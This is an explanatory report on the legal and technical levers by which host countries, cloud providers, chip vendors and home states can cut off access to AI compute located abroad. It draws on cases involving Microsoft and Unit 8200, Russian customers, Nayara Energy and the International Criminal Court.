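# Control over compute hosted abroad: what host countries and providers can cut off

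## Who stands between a user and compute hosted abroad?

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Most of it now comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which data centres house by the thousand. The US company Nvidia sells the most of these chips. A company, ministry or army that needs compute can pay for remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network, and the chips may well be in another country. This is usually quicker than building a data centre, but it leaves the user dependent on companies and governments elsewhere, some of which can end or suspend the access (a "cut-off").

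In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a Brazilian company is training a language model on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs that a French cloud company runs in a data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia is the host country because the data centre is on its territory. The French company is the provider, and France is its home state, whose law binds the company wherever it does business. The United States is the chip-supplier state because US export law applies to the chips in any country they reach.

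Any one of ten parties could stop this training run. The Malaysian government could close the site. The power company, the network carriers and the landlord (if the French company only rents the floor) could each withdraw a service. The French company could suspend the customer, either on its own initiative or because the French government ordered it to. A bank that financed the GPUs could repossess them if the provider stopped paying. Nvidia could withhold software and parts, and the US government could act through Nvidia or through its export rules. Brazil could forbid its own company to send the data abroad.

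### The layers, and how fast each one fails

Brookings (2026) finds concentrated choke points throughout the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to talent and governance. Someone already using compute abroad depends on fewer things, but all of them must work at the same time. Losing some of them causes harm much sooner than losing others. The times given here are rough estimates for large commercial sites, and individual sites may differ.

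The host country's national and local authorities control land and permits, and can stop a project before construction by refusing either. Closing a running site this way normally takes months of notices and appeals, unless the government uses emergency powers. Some projects do run into trouble before construction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of them. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country, or a shortage of money, energy, skilled people or chips.

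Electricity usually comes from a grid company, though some sites generate their own. When the grid fails, batteries can power the machines for minutes and diesel generators for perhaps a day or two, or longer if fuel deliveries continue. A cooling failure leaves less time, because densely packed AI chips overheat within minutes once the coolant stops, and then shut themselves down. Developers limit how much training progress a shutdown destroys by saving the model's state at intervals, as a "checkpoint". They can resume from the last checkpoint on other machines if they keep a copy outside the affected building.

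Telecom carriers and cable owners run the network links, under the rules of the host country and of the countries along the route. The damage from a cut link depends on what the user is running. A training run whose data is already in the building can continue for days, though its owner can't steer it or collect the result, but a model that answers customers over the link stops being useful at once. Distance also matters less for training. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), which draws on interviews with ten specialists from policy, research and cloud companies, reports that developers can usually send training work to a distant data centre without much loss of performance, whereas a voice assistant suffers if the servers are too far from the speaker. So a user who only trains abroad has a wider choice of replacement hosts than one who serves the public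 from there.

The data center's operator controls physical access, the power supply to each rack and the technicians, so it can shut off a row of machines in minutes. If a bank or leasing firm owns the chips, it can repossess them after a default, but this usually takes weeks or months of legal steps.

The fastest way to cut off a user is through the provider's software and accounts, which control who may log in, which machines start and who can read the stored files. An administrator on another continent can suspend a customer within minutes. The administrators' own nationality therefore matters too. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) recommends that buyers of "sovereign" cloud services vet operating staff by citizenship and specify the location and nationality of support staff in the contract.

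The chip vendor's control takes effect more slowly. If the vendor withdraws support, drivers and libraries already on the machines mostly keep working, apart from licensed software that expires. But the customer loses security fixes, support for newer software and spare parts, so the cluster shrinks machine by machine over months and years. The vendor matters far more for the next cluster than for the current one. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe a supply chain in which Nvidia leads in design, TSMC of Taiwan dominates fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

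### Renting, leasing and colocation

The number of these parties that can cut off the Brazilian company's compute depends on what the company has bought. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it, while the provider controls everything underneath. A customer that leases a whole cluster gets exclusive use of a known set of machines for months or years, and often installs its own operating system and job scheduler. Under colocation, the customer buys the machines and places them in a building that someone else runs and powers.

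| | IaaS | Lease of a whole cluster | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Provider or its financier | Provider or its financier | Customer or its financier |
| Holder of the top administrator rights | Provider | Usually split: customer for the software, provider for hardware management and network | Customer |
| Quickest switch in the hands of the company on site | Suspending the account | Closing the network or the hardware-management system | Cutting the power or locking the doors |
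| Home state that can order the company to use it | Provider's | Provider's | Building operator's |
| What the customer can take elsewhere | Its data, if it has copies | Its data, if it has copies | Its data and, with permission, the machines |

"With permission" in the last column means that, to bring its GPUs home from Malaysia, the company would need access from the building operator, clearance from Malaysian customs and, in many cases, a licence under US export rules, which apply to the chips whoever owns them. Colocation therefore prevents a provider from cutting the customer off by disabling its account, but leaves the customer with a large asset abroad. An IaaS customer can be locked out within minutes, but it has no hardware to lose and can try to rent from another provider the same day, if one has spare capacity and will accept it.

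A customer's service often depends on more than one of these contracts. The French provider may rent IaaS to hundreds of customers while being a colocation tenant itself, in which case its landlord can cut them all off. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also note that a private cluster, which a company builds for its own work, can become shared cloud capacity once the company's own demand falls. To find out who can cut it off, a customer has to ask about the contracts its provider depends on.

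### Two grounds for a state's authority

Governments claim authority over such compute on two main legal grounds. Malaysia's claim rests on the territorial principle, which gives a state authority over conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. France's rests on the nationality principle, which gives a state authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues take both principles from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a standard American summary of the field. They call the provider a "jurisdictional hook" because a government can use a company at home to reach a data centre overseas. They add that a state with a legal claim can't necessarily restrict the use of the machines, since that depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states.

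The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the standard example of a conflict between the two claims. In 2013 US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant does not apply in Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress then passed the Act, which requires a US company that receives a valid warrant to hand over data in its control, wherever the data is stored. But under Article 48 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. A US provider with a server in Frankfurt may therefore have to risk breaking one law to obey the other. China's counterpart to the CLOUD Act is its National Intelligence Law, which Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You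 Buying?* describes as obliging Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

The CLOUD Act deals only with disclosure. To cut off a foreign customer, Washington would need other law, such as sanctions or export controls. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without authorisation, as S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* explains, so a customer who alone holds the keys has at least a partial defence against a warrant served on its provider. Encryption does not protect that customer if the provider suspends its account. But a government that can order its companies to hand over data from a server abroad can, on the same legal principle, order them to shut the server down. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) argues that the US and Chinese governments have both already shown that they can "weaponize" their companies'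 network hubs for security ends.

If France told the provider to drop the Brazilian customer and Malaysia told it to keep serving that customer, the provider would probably obey France. Its directors live in France, and the people with the administrator passwords most likely do too. Malaysia could seize the building, but it would have to run the machines without those people. Richardson and colleagues expect that a government wanting to use its companies this way would have to negotiate with the host countries, as governments have negotiated over access to data since the CLOUD Act.

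Prospective buyers have noticed that control over compute depends on more than its location. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many countries now insist on full operational control of the cloud services they use, and some on majority local ownership. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, part of a June 2026 package, also covers more than location. Of its four assurance levels, the lower two concern where data is stored and processed, while the upper two concern who governs the service and holds the operating privileges, according to *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026). Public bodies would also have to assess the risk of a service disruption, and would get twelve months to leave a provider that proved too risky. That is a reasonable period for a planned move, but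 a customer whose account has just been cut off would not have that time.

### Whose territory, whose companies, whose chips

To assess how much of the world's compute falls under each kind of claim, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A country can have a lot of compute on its territory even if foreign companies own the data centres and supply the chips.

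*Compute North vs. Compute South* provides the earliest global count of cloud compute by territory. It lists every cloud region that six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) showed on their websites and customer interfaces in October 2023. A region is a cluster of connected data centres around one place. The paper found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent GPUs in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries. China (27) and the United States (22) together had almost as many of these GPU regions as the other 28 countries combined.

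The paper then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had Nvidia's A100 or H100, the chips most useful for training at the time. These make up the "Compute North", which could in principle inspect or refuse a model before anyone trains it. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had nothing better than the V100, a 2017 chip suited to running finished models. Malaysia, with its single GPU region, was in this group. The remaining countries formed a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud GPUs, so anyone there who uses such a service relies on compute abroad.

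The census counted regions and chip types but could not count chips, because the companies keep those numbers secret. A region with a handful of A100s therefore counts as much as one with tens of thousands. The census also left out Google's own TPU chips and private clusters. The interviewees thought that better data would show a larger American lead. The OECD's *AI compute* pages have since used an automated version of the method, which queries the providers' systems for each "availability zone", a smaller unit than the region. These pages also show only which chips are on offer, not how many.

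The classification is also out of date. Hawkins and colleagues added three European providers for their 2025 paper, bringing the total to nine companies with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware fit for training. Only Brazil qualified in South America, although the earlier census had also found GPU regions in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the providers withdrew old chips from those three countries or the new count excludes such chips, so the two sets of totals do not establish a trend.

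At the second level, The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that US companies run 87 of those 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States hosts only 26, so American companies run at least 61 in other countries. The EU hosts 27. European governments can send inspectors to any of them, but at least 21 must belong to companies headquartered under US or Chinese jurisdiction.

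The review of 775 projects examines the same level with a different method, and it includes supercomputers and private sites that a census of cloud companies misses. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries one at a time with the AI search tool Perplexity, searched by hand where it gave no clear answer, and reviewed the entries manually. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found projects in 123 countries with an existing and planned value of $360 billion. They counted any company that ran a site or supplied cloud services there as an operator. Few owners publish chip numbers, so the review uses investment as a proxy for compute.

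| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| – of which outside China | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, so their projects are larger on average. The paper puts the foreign-operated share of value at about 53%, but that includes projects Chinese companies operate in China. Without them, the share is roughly 49%.

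Richardson and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of the world's capacity US authority could reach. They start with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54% of world capacity is in the United States, then add the 48% of the rest that is American-operated, which gives about 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The same calculation for AI data centres gives 80%.

This number could be too low or too high. It assumes that US companies run none of the 36% of value for which no operator is known. If they ran three quarters of it, as they do of the part with known operators, the total would be closer to 90%. But public information on Chinese data centres is thin, which inflates the American share, and the title of Synergy's release suggests that its 54% refers only to hyperscale (very large) sites. The list of operators also includes Equinix, whose main business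 is colocation, so some of the 48% represents control over physical access and electricity rather than over accounts. Three quarters seems a reasonable estimate of the compute over which Washington could assert a claim, but the share it could switch off within hours is surely smaller.

Concentration is even greater at the third level, the chips. Every AI project whose GPU type Richardson and colleagues could identify used an American design. Definitions of sovereignty tend to leave chips out. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, from Australia's QUT, asks for data centres in Australia and under Australian control, but its definition doesn't cover the chips inside them. The strictest test that ITPro quotes from the 2025 study also omits chips. It requires data centres on home soil, run by domestically owned cloud companies, and only the United States, China and a handful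 of European countries pass. If the test also required a domestic chip vendor, most of the European countries would fail. Even China's position would be weaker, because its cloud regions in the 2023 census ran mainly on Nvidia's V100, though Chinese companies have since invested in their own accelerators.

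## How can a provider cut off a foreign customer, and when has one done it?

A provider controls its customers' accounts, so it can cut off a customer within minutes, without a court order or a technician on site. It can also impose milder restrictions than a full lockout, and some providers have started with those.

### From refusing new capacity to ending the contract

The mildest measure is to refuse new capacity. Every cloud account has a quota that caps how many machines of each type the customer can run. The provider can freeze the quota or decline to renew a reservation, perhaps because the customer failed a know-your-customer (KYC) check or because Nvidia attached conditions to the GPUs it sold. The Brazilian company with 4,000 GPUs in Malaysia could keep training until its reservation ended, and could look for other GPUs in the meantime.

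The provider can also block a service or a region. It might withdraw GPU machines but keep providing file storage, or refuse every customer from one country. A country-wide block depends on how well the provider can identify that country's customers. A customer can get around a check on network addresses by routing its traffic through another country, but to get around a check on place of incorporation, it needs a company elsewhere to sign up on its behalf. Many Russian organisations bought Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts or other workarounds, according to BleepingComputer.

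Suspending an account is more drastic, though "account" can mean one employee's login or a company's whole subscription. Disabling a login leaves the machines working for everyone else. When a provider suspends the subscription, it normally shuts the machines down, and any training run loses its progress since the last checkpoint. The checkpoint usually survives, but the customer can't open it or copy it to another provider.

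A provider can make a customer's data unreadable by withholding the encryption keys. Large clouds encrypt stored files, and the provider manages the keys by default. If the provider disables a key, a machine that has already unlocked its disk often keeps running until someone restarts it. The provider can restore access by enabling the key again, but if it destroys the key, the data is permanently lost. Customers can keep the keys themselves, and *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave them more tools for this in October 2026.

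Withholding updates matters most to customers who run the provider's software on their own premises. One example is Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform that can do some kinds of work while disconnected for a time. Without updates, such a system keeps running but accumulates known security holes.

Finally, the provider can end the contract, after which it will delete the customer's data. Under their standard terms, Amazon normally keeps a former customer's files for 30 days and Microsoft for 90 so that the customer can retrieve them, but sanctions can eliminate this grace period.

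The table gives the usual effects at a large cloud company. Contracts and technical set-ups differ, so the times are estimates.

| Measure | Running jobs | Stored data | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new capacity | Continue until the reservation ends | Available | Minutes, if the machines are still free |
| Blocking a service or region | Stop in the blocked service | Out of reach if it sits in that service | Minutes to hours |
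| Suspending one login | Continue | Available to colleagues | Minutes |
| Suspending a whole subscription | Stop | Intact but out of reach | Hours, plus the work since the last checkpoint |
| Withholding keys | Often continue until a restart | Intact but unreadable | Minutes, or never if the provider destroys the key |
| Withholding updates | Continue, with growing security risk | Available | Days |
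| Ending the contract | Stop | Lost after any grace period | Weeks or months, for a new contract, new capacity and a fresh upload |

### Cut-offs that the provider chose

In the best-documented case of a provider acting on its own initiative, Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, wrote to employees about the findings and announced that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

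Microsoft cut off particular subscriptions, including storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The review had found evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith presented the cut-off as enforcement of the company's own terms of service and mentioned no order from the Dutch or US government.

The cutoff may have come too late to affect the unit much. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to the Guardian reporting quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army responded to the newspaper's request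 for comment.

The first stage of the withdrawal from Russia was also largely the companies' choice, though they made it under heavy political pressure. Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia on 4 March 2022, and stopped other business there to comply with sanctions. A few days later Amazon stopped accepting new AWS customers from Russia and Belarus. AWS had no data centres in Russia, so its existing Russian customers were all using compute abroad. Neither company cut off its existing Russian customers at that point. Daniel Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that it was only a matter of time before they did. Microsoft did so two years later, to comply with a European regulation.

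### Cut-offs that a government required

In December 2023 the EU prohibited the supply of certain management and design software to organisations incorporated in Russia, effective 20 March 2024. Microsoft notified affected customers that they would then lose access to the products and to "any data stored in them". The Russian state news agency TASS listed more than 50 affected products, including Azure. Microsoft then postponed the cut-off to the end of March to give customers more time. When it began, the Russian reseller Softline described it as "rolling shutdowns", according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft blocks Russian corporate clients from cloud services* (2024). Individual users kept their access.

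Softline urged companies to back up their files and offered to move them to Russian services such as Yandex 360. The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* quotes the head of a Russian manufacturers' association, who said that Microsoft had warned its customers early enough for them to copy their data, but that not every departing company had given such notice. He said Oracle had left more abruptly and customers had lost licences they had already paid for, which led to lawsuits among distributors, integrators and customers. Large banks had no domestic equivalent for some of their systems and asked the Russian government to let them delay the switch until 2027.

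It's less clear what Amazon did to its existing Russian customers. Softline shared a letter from Amazon similar to Microsoft's. But when The Record asked, AWS confirmed only that it had allowed no new Russian customers since March 2022.

European sanctions also led Microsoft to suspend services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13%. Nayara runs a refinery in Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft probably suspended services on 22 July, judging by the Reuters sources cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, though other reports suggest 28 July. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data and from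 tools for which it had "fully paid-up licences". Nayara sued Microsoft and turned to the Indian company Rediff so that employees could communicate.

The Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services that Wednesday, shortly before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara then announced that its data was intact and that there had been "no disruption to business continuity", according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). This seems to conflict with its complaint to the court that staff couldn't reach their email or the company data they needed for daily work. The refinery cut production in those weeks, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

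Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and it may have had a point. Microsoft restored the services while the sanctions were still in force, and said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. So either the law had never required the suspension or the EU was willing to tolerate an exception. A careful legal department will often suspend service before asking whether it has to, because a breach of sanctions can cost far more than one customer's fees.

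In both cases, a government outside the provider's home country was behind the cut-off. Microsoft followed European law because it has subsidiaries and a great deal of business in Europe. A customer that wants to know which governments could make its provider cut it off therefore has to consider every large market where the provider operates, as well as the provider's home country.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is the main case of pressure from the provider's home state. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft disputes this, but in a statement to the Danish press it referred to "the disconnection of [the court's] sanctioned official from Microsoft services". It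 said it had never suspended services to the court, and declined to say more, citing customer confidentiality.

Both statements can be true, since a provider can disconnect one user and keep the customer. The dispute is about who disconnected Khan. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, decided to cut Khan off, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which cites a report in The Register. So the company's firmest denial no longer stands. If Microsoft did tell the court that it could not lawfully serve Khan, it makes little difference whose administrator disabled the login.

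On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individual officials of the International Criminal Court to the whole court. The sanctions bar the court from using US technology companies, banks and dollars, and give American businesses six months to wind down their dealings with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). After that, companies that still serve the court without permission risk civil and criminal penalties. The United States has also issued general licences, which are standing exemptions from the ban. General licence 14 covers internet communication services, including email, web hosting and video calls, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. The court may therefore keep its email, but a licence for communication services doesn't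 obviously cover rented GPUs or software that searches and analyses evidence.

The court has had more than a year to prepare. After the Khan affair it switched from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a German product. Yet Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* reports that in October 2026 court officials were still worried about their reliance on Microsoft products and related systems, and the acting chief prosecutor said the court was looking for alternatives. TASS has reported that Microsoft ended its cooperation with the court before the sanctions, a claim repeated in Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*. But the claim comes from one defence lawyer and fits poorly with what the court's own officials were saying weeks later.

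### Money and reputation

Milward told the MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long". Losing customers' trust is a good reason not to cut them off, but losing revenue is a weaker one, at least for AI chips. At the same hearing, a representative of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, said it had $55 billion in unfilled orders as of the third quarter of 2025. A provider with such a backlog could probably rent the Brazilian company's 4,000 GPUs to someone else within days.

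Lost trust harms a provider more because it spreads to customers who have no dispute with the provider. The ICC's move to openDesk is a small example, and Cybernews reports that some governments have followed. But a provider can also cut off a customer to protect its reputation. In the Israeli case, Microsoft faced press reports and concern among its own employees, and continuing to provide the services would also have damaged its reputation.

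The US government also has a stake in this trust, since technology is one of the country's largest exports. Peter Harrell, a Georgetown University scholar quoted by Cybernews, reads general licence 14 as an attempt to avoid giving Europe's "digital sovereignty" movement another argument. Milward made a similar point to reassure the committee, saying that America has little reason to cut off an ally that buys its services. The committee's chair replied that the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland. Commercial interest probably protects most customers in ordinary times, but it offers less protection to a customer that the provider's home state treats as an enemy, as the ICC has found.

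### Courts

A customer's best chance in court is an emergency order from a judge in a country where the provider has staff, property and other customers. Nayara sued in India, where Microsoft has a large business, and got its services back two days after the court issued notice. Because Microsoft had already restored the services, the court closed the case without ruling that the suspension was unlawful, and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The speed is encouraging for other customers, but the case sets little precedent. Russian customers of AWS were in a worse position because Amazon had no offices or infrastructure in Russia, which left a Russian court little to seize.

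European governments are also considering using the EU's "blocking statute" to protect the ICC. The statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called it the "nuclear option", and the Netherlands has asked Brussels to prepare it. It applies to companies incorporated in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American groups. If the EU applied it to the US sanctions on the court, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary could face a European penalty for dropping the court, while its parent could face prosecution in the United States for serving it. Microsoft would probably accept the European penalty, because US authorities can act against the parent's directors personally. The statute should work better at keeping European banks and software companies working for the court.

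### Contract terms

Israel tried to rule out a cut-off in advance in Project Nimbus, its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the contract forbids the companies from revoking or restricting Israel's access, even if they change their policies or find that Israel's use violates their terms of service. A company that did so would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. The outlets also reported that the companies were to signal Israel secretly if they had handed its data to a foreign court. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

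If the reports are accurate, this term looks quite enforceable if Google or Amazon chose to cut off service. Both companies have data centres in Israel, so an Israeli court could order them to continue and seize assets if they refused. The court would find it harder to keep the service running if engineers abroad stopped maintaining it. The term looks weak against an order from the US government. A contract with a foreign government doesn't excuse an American company from obeying American sanctions, so Israel could at best claim damages.

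Microsoft's European pledge addresses a danger that the Nimbus term does not. In April 2025 the company promised to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. It also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep operating if it lost in court. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end". He also described a new governance structure for the EU, which Britain could join.

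A government could probably enforce Microsoft's promise to litigate, but Microsoft has not promised to win or to keep the service running during the case. Sanctions can take effect the day the president signs them, so the customer would need a judge to suspend the order almost at once. In September 2020 a federal judge in California suspended the government's ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat just before it took effect, because the ban threatened the free speech of its American users. A European ministry that rents servers would struggle to make that argument, and US courts generally defer to the president on national security.

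The pledge is also narrow. It concerns an order to stop cloud operations in Europe, whereas the ICC sanctions target a single customer. The binding clause is for national governments and the Commission, so it doesn't appear to cover an international court. In a long dispute, the copies of the code in Switzerland could be more useful than the lawsuit if the European partners had enough trained staff and hardware to run the code.

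### Military customers: what the provider sees, and who gets out in time

Microsoft knew that Israel's defence ministry was its customer but apparently didn't know what Unit 8200 kept in the storage it rented. Microsoft's reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because the company's privacy commitments forbid it in this type of investigation. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. They could establish from these that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

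A provider often can't tell what a military customer is using its services for. It can see how much storage and computing time the customer buys, in which region, and which ready-made AI services it calls, but not readily whether the files are intercepted calls or payroll records. It sees even less under IaaS, where the customer runs its own software, and a colocation landlord sees little beyond electricity use and network traffic. A KYC check wouldn't have solved the problem for Microsoft, because it establishes who the customer is, and Microsoft already knew that. Microsoft has since decided to vet national-security contracts more closely before signing them, according to the Libyan news site Ean Libya.

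The unit had 50 days between the Guardian's first article and Microsoft's announcement. The newspaper reported that the collection of recordings held up to 8,000 terabytes. Copying that much data takes a little over a week at 100 gigabits a second and about 74 days at 10 gigabits a second, so a customer with an ordinary corporate connection would not have finished before the cut-off. The unit evidently had enough bandwidth and somewhere to put the data. If it did move to AWS, and if its use there falls under the Nimbus contract, its new provider, unlike Microsoft, has reportedly agreed not to enforce its terms of service.

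Microsoft could have stopped the unit from moving its data by suspending the account on 6 August, but it would have been acting against a government customer on a newspaper's allegations. It announced a review first, which gave it better evidence but also gave the unit time to leave. Any provider that investigates before it acts gives the customer the same chance, unless it can keep the investigation secret.

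How far this applies to other armed forces depends on what they run. Ruohonen and colleagues propose to score the difficulty of leaving a cloud by multiplying the share of a system's components hosted there by the provider's lock-in, rated from 0 to 1. They assume, without measuring it, a lock-in above 0.9 for American clouds in Europe. Unit 8200's quick exit suggests that this is too high for plain storage, but it may be about right for an army that has built its targeting or translation software around one provider's AI services. Such an army would have to rewrite and test the software, and might have to wait months for free GPUs at another provider.

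## What can a host country do to the data centres on its soil?

A host government can stop any data centre on its territory, because it controls the land, the grid and the network links, and can fine or arrest the people on site. Stopping one customer without harming the others is harder, because the government can't normally log in to the provider's systems and suspend a single account the way Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Taking over the machines and using them is harder still.

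### From permits to seizure

Permits give a host country the most power before a site opens, when it loses little by refusing one. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of the electricity they use. The Greek site InfoCom (2025) counts this pause among the causes of the data centre boom in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. Once a site is running, the government can suspend its operating licence, or refuse to renew it, if the site breaches fire, building or environmental rules. Either step closes the site to all its customers, after any notice and appeals the law provides for.

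Cutting the electricity is faster. The government can order the grid company to disconnect a site, which can then run only until its backup power runs out. It can also ration the supply. Rationing is hard to challenge in court, because a government can apply it to a whole industry and blame a shortage. But if a 100-megawatt site is cut to 50 megawatts, the provider chooses which customers to switch off, and it may not choose the one the government dislikes.

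Cutting the network links is about as quick. The government can order carriers to disconnect one site, or shut down the internet for a region or the whole country. It can also block traffic to particular addresses, but a customer can often get around that by connecting through another country. A full shutdown prevents this, but it also cuts off the host's own banks and ministries if they use the same site.

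To act against a single customer, the host country usually has to order the company that runs the machines to do it. This is simple with colocation, because the landlord knows which racks belong to the customer and can cut their power without a password. Under IaaS, the provider's software decides which machines run whose work, so the landlord can't tell which ones the customer is using, and the host country needs the provider's help. If Malaysia ordered the French provider to drop the Brazilian company, administrators in France could refuse. Malaysia could then threaten to fine the provider's local subsidiary or cut power to the whole site. Most providers would probably give up one customer to save the site.

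With sanctions, a host country doesn't have to work out which contract to target. They make it an offence for anyone in the country to deal with the customer, so the landlord, the bank and the provider's local subsidiary all have to withdraw. Not every host is willing to use them. In 2024 Malaysia's home minister told visiting US Treasury officials that his country recognises only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council.

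Finally, the government can seize the machines as evidence in a criminal case, for a customs offence, under emergency powers or by nationalising the company. In 2021 police in the Malaysian city of Miri seized 1,069 bitcoin-mining machines in raids over stolen electricity, then crushed them with a steamroller. Destroying the machines is enough for a government that only wants to end someone's access.

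### Running the machines after a seizure

A government that wants to use the machines has more to do. If Malaysia took over the French provider's site, it would find encrypted disks and hardware controllers whose passwords are held in France. Competent engineers could get past much of this by wiping the disks, resetting the controllers and installing free software. They could have working GPUs within weeks or months, but they would not get the Brazilian company's model if the company or the French provider had encrypted it properly and kept the keys elsewhere.

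This estimate applies to standard Nvidia servers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's custom servers depend on control software that neither company sells, so a host country might never get much use from them.

The host would also need people who can keep a large cluster running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. An experienced team restarts the job and replaces the faulty part. A host that had just seized the site would have few such people and would get no more parts from Nvidia. It could probably run smaller jobs for a year or two as the cluster shrank.

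Almost any host country can deny access to the data centres on its soil, but only a few could make good use of the data centres if they seized them. Those few include countries with their own cloud industry, such as India or Singapore, which have the most foreign business to lose.

### Bitcoin mining in China and Kazakhstan

No government is publicly known to have shut down its country's AI data centres. The best available comparison is bitcoin mining, in which specialised chips compete to solve mathematical puzzles by making enormous numbers of guesses. Analysts can estimate the network's total rate of guessing, called its hashrate, from how quickly the puzzles are solved, so a national shutdown shows up in public figures within days.

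China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Rauchs (2021), then at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found in *Geographic shift* that the global hashrate fell by 38% that month, roughly China's previous share. The Centre locates miners using data from four mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings). The hashrate rose by 20% in July and August, making up part of the loss. According to the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it hit a low of 57.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second on 27 June and took just under six months to recover, reaching 193.64 by 21 December, close to its level before the ban.

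The low point was about 70% below the December level. The smaller figure of 38% presumably compares monthly averages, and daily estimates are noisy because they depend on luck in solving puzzles.

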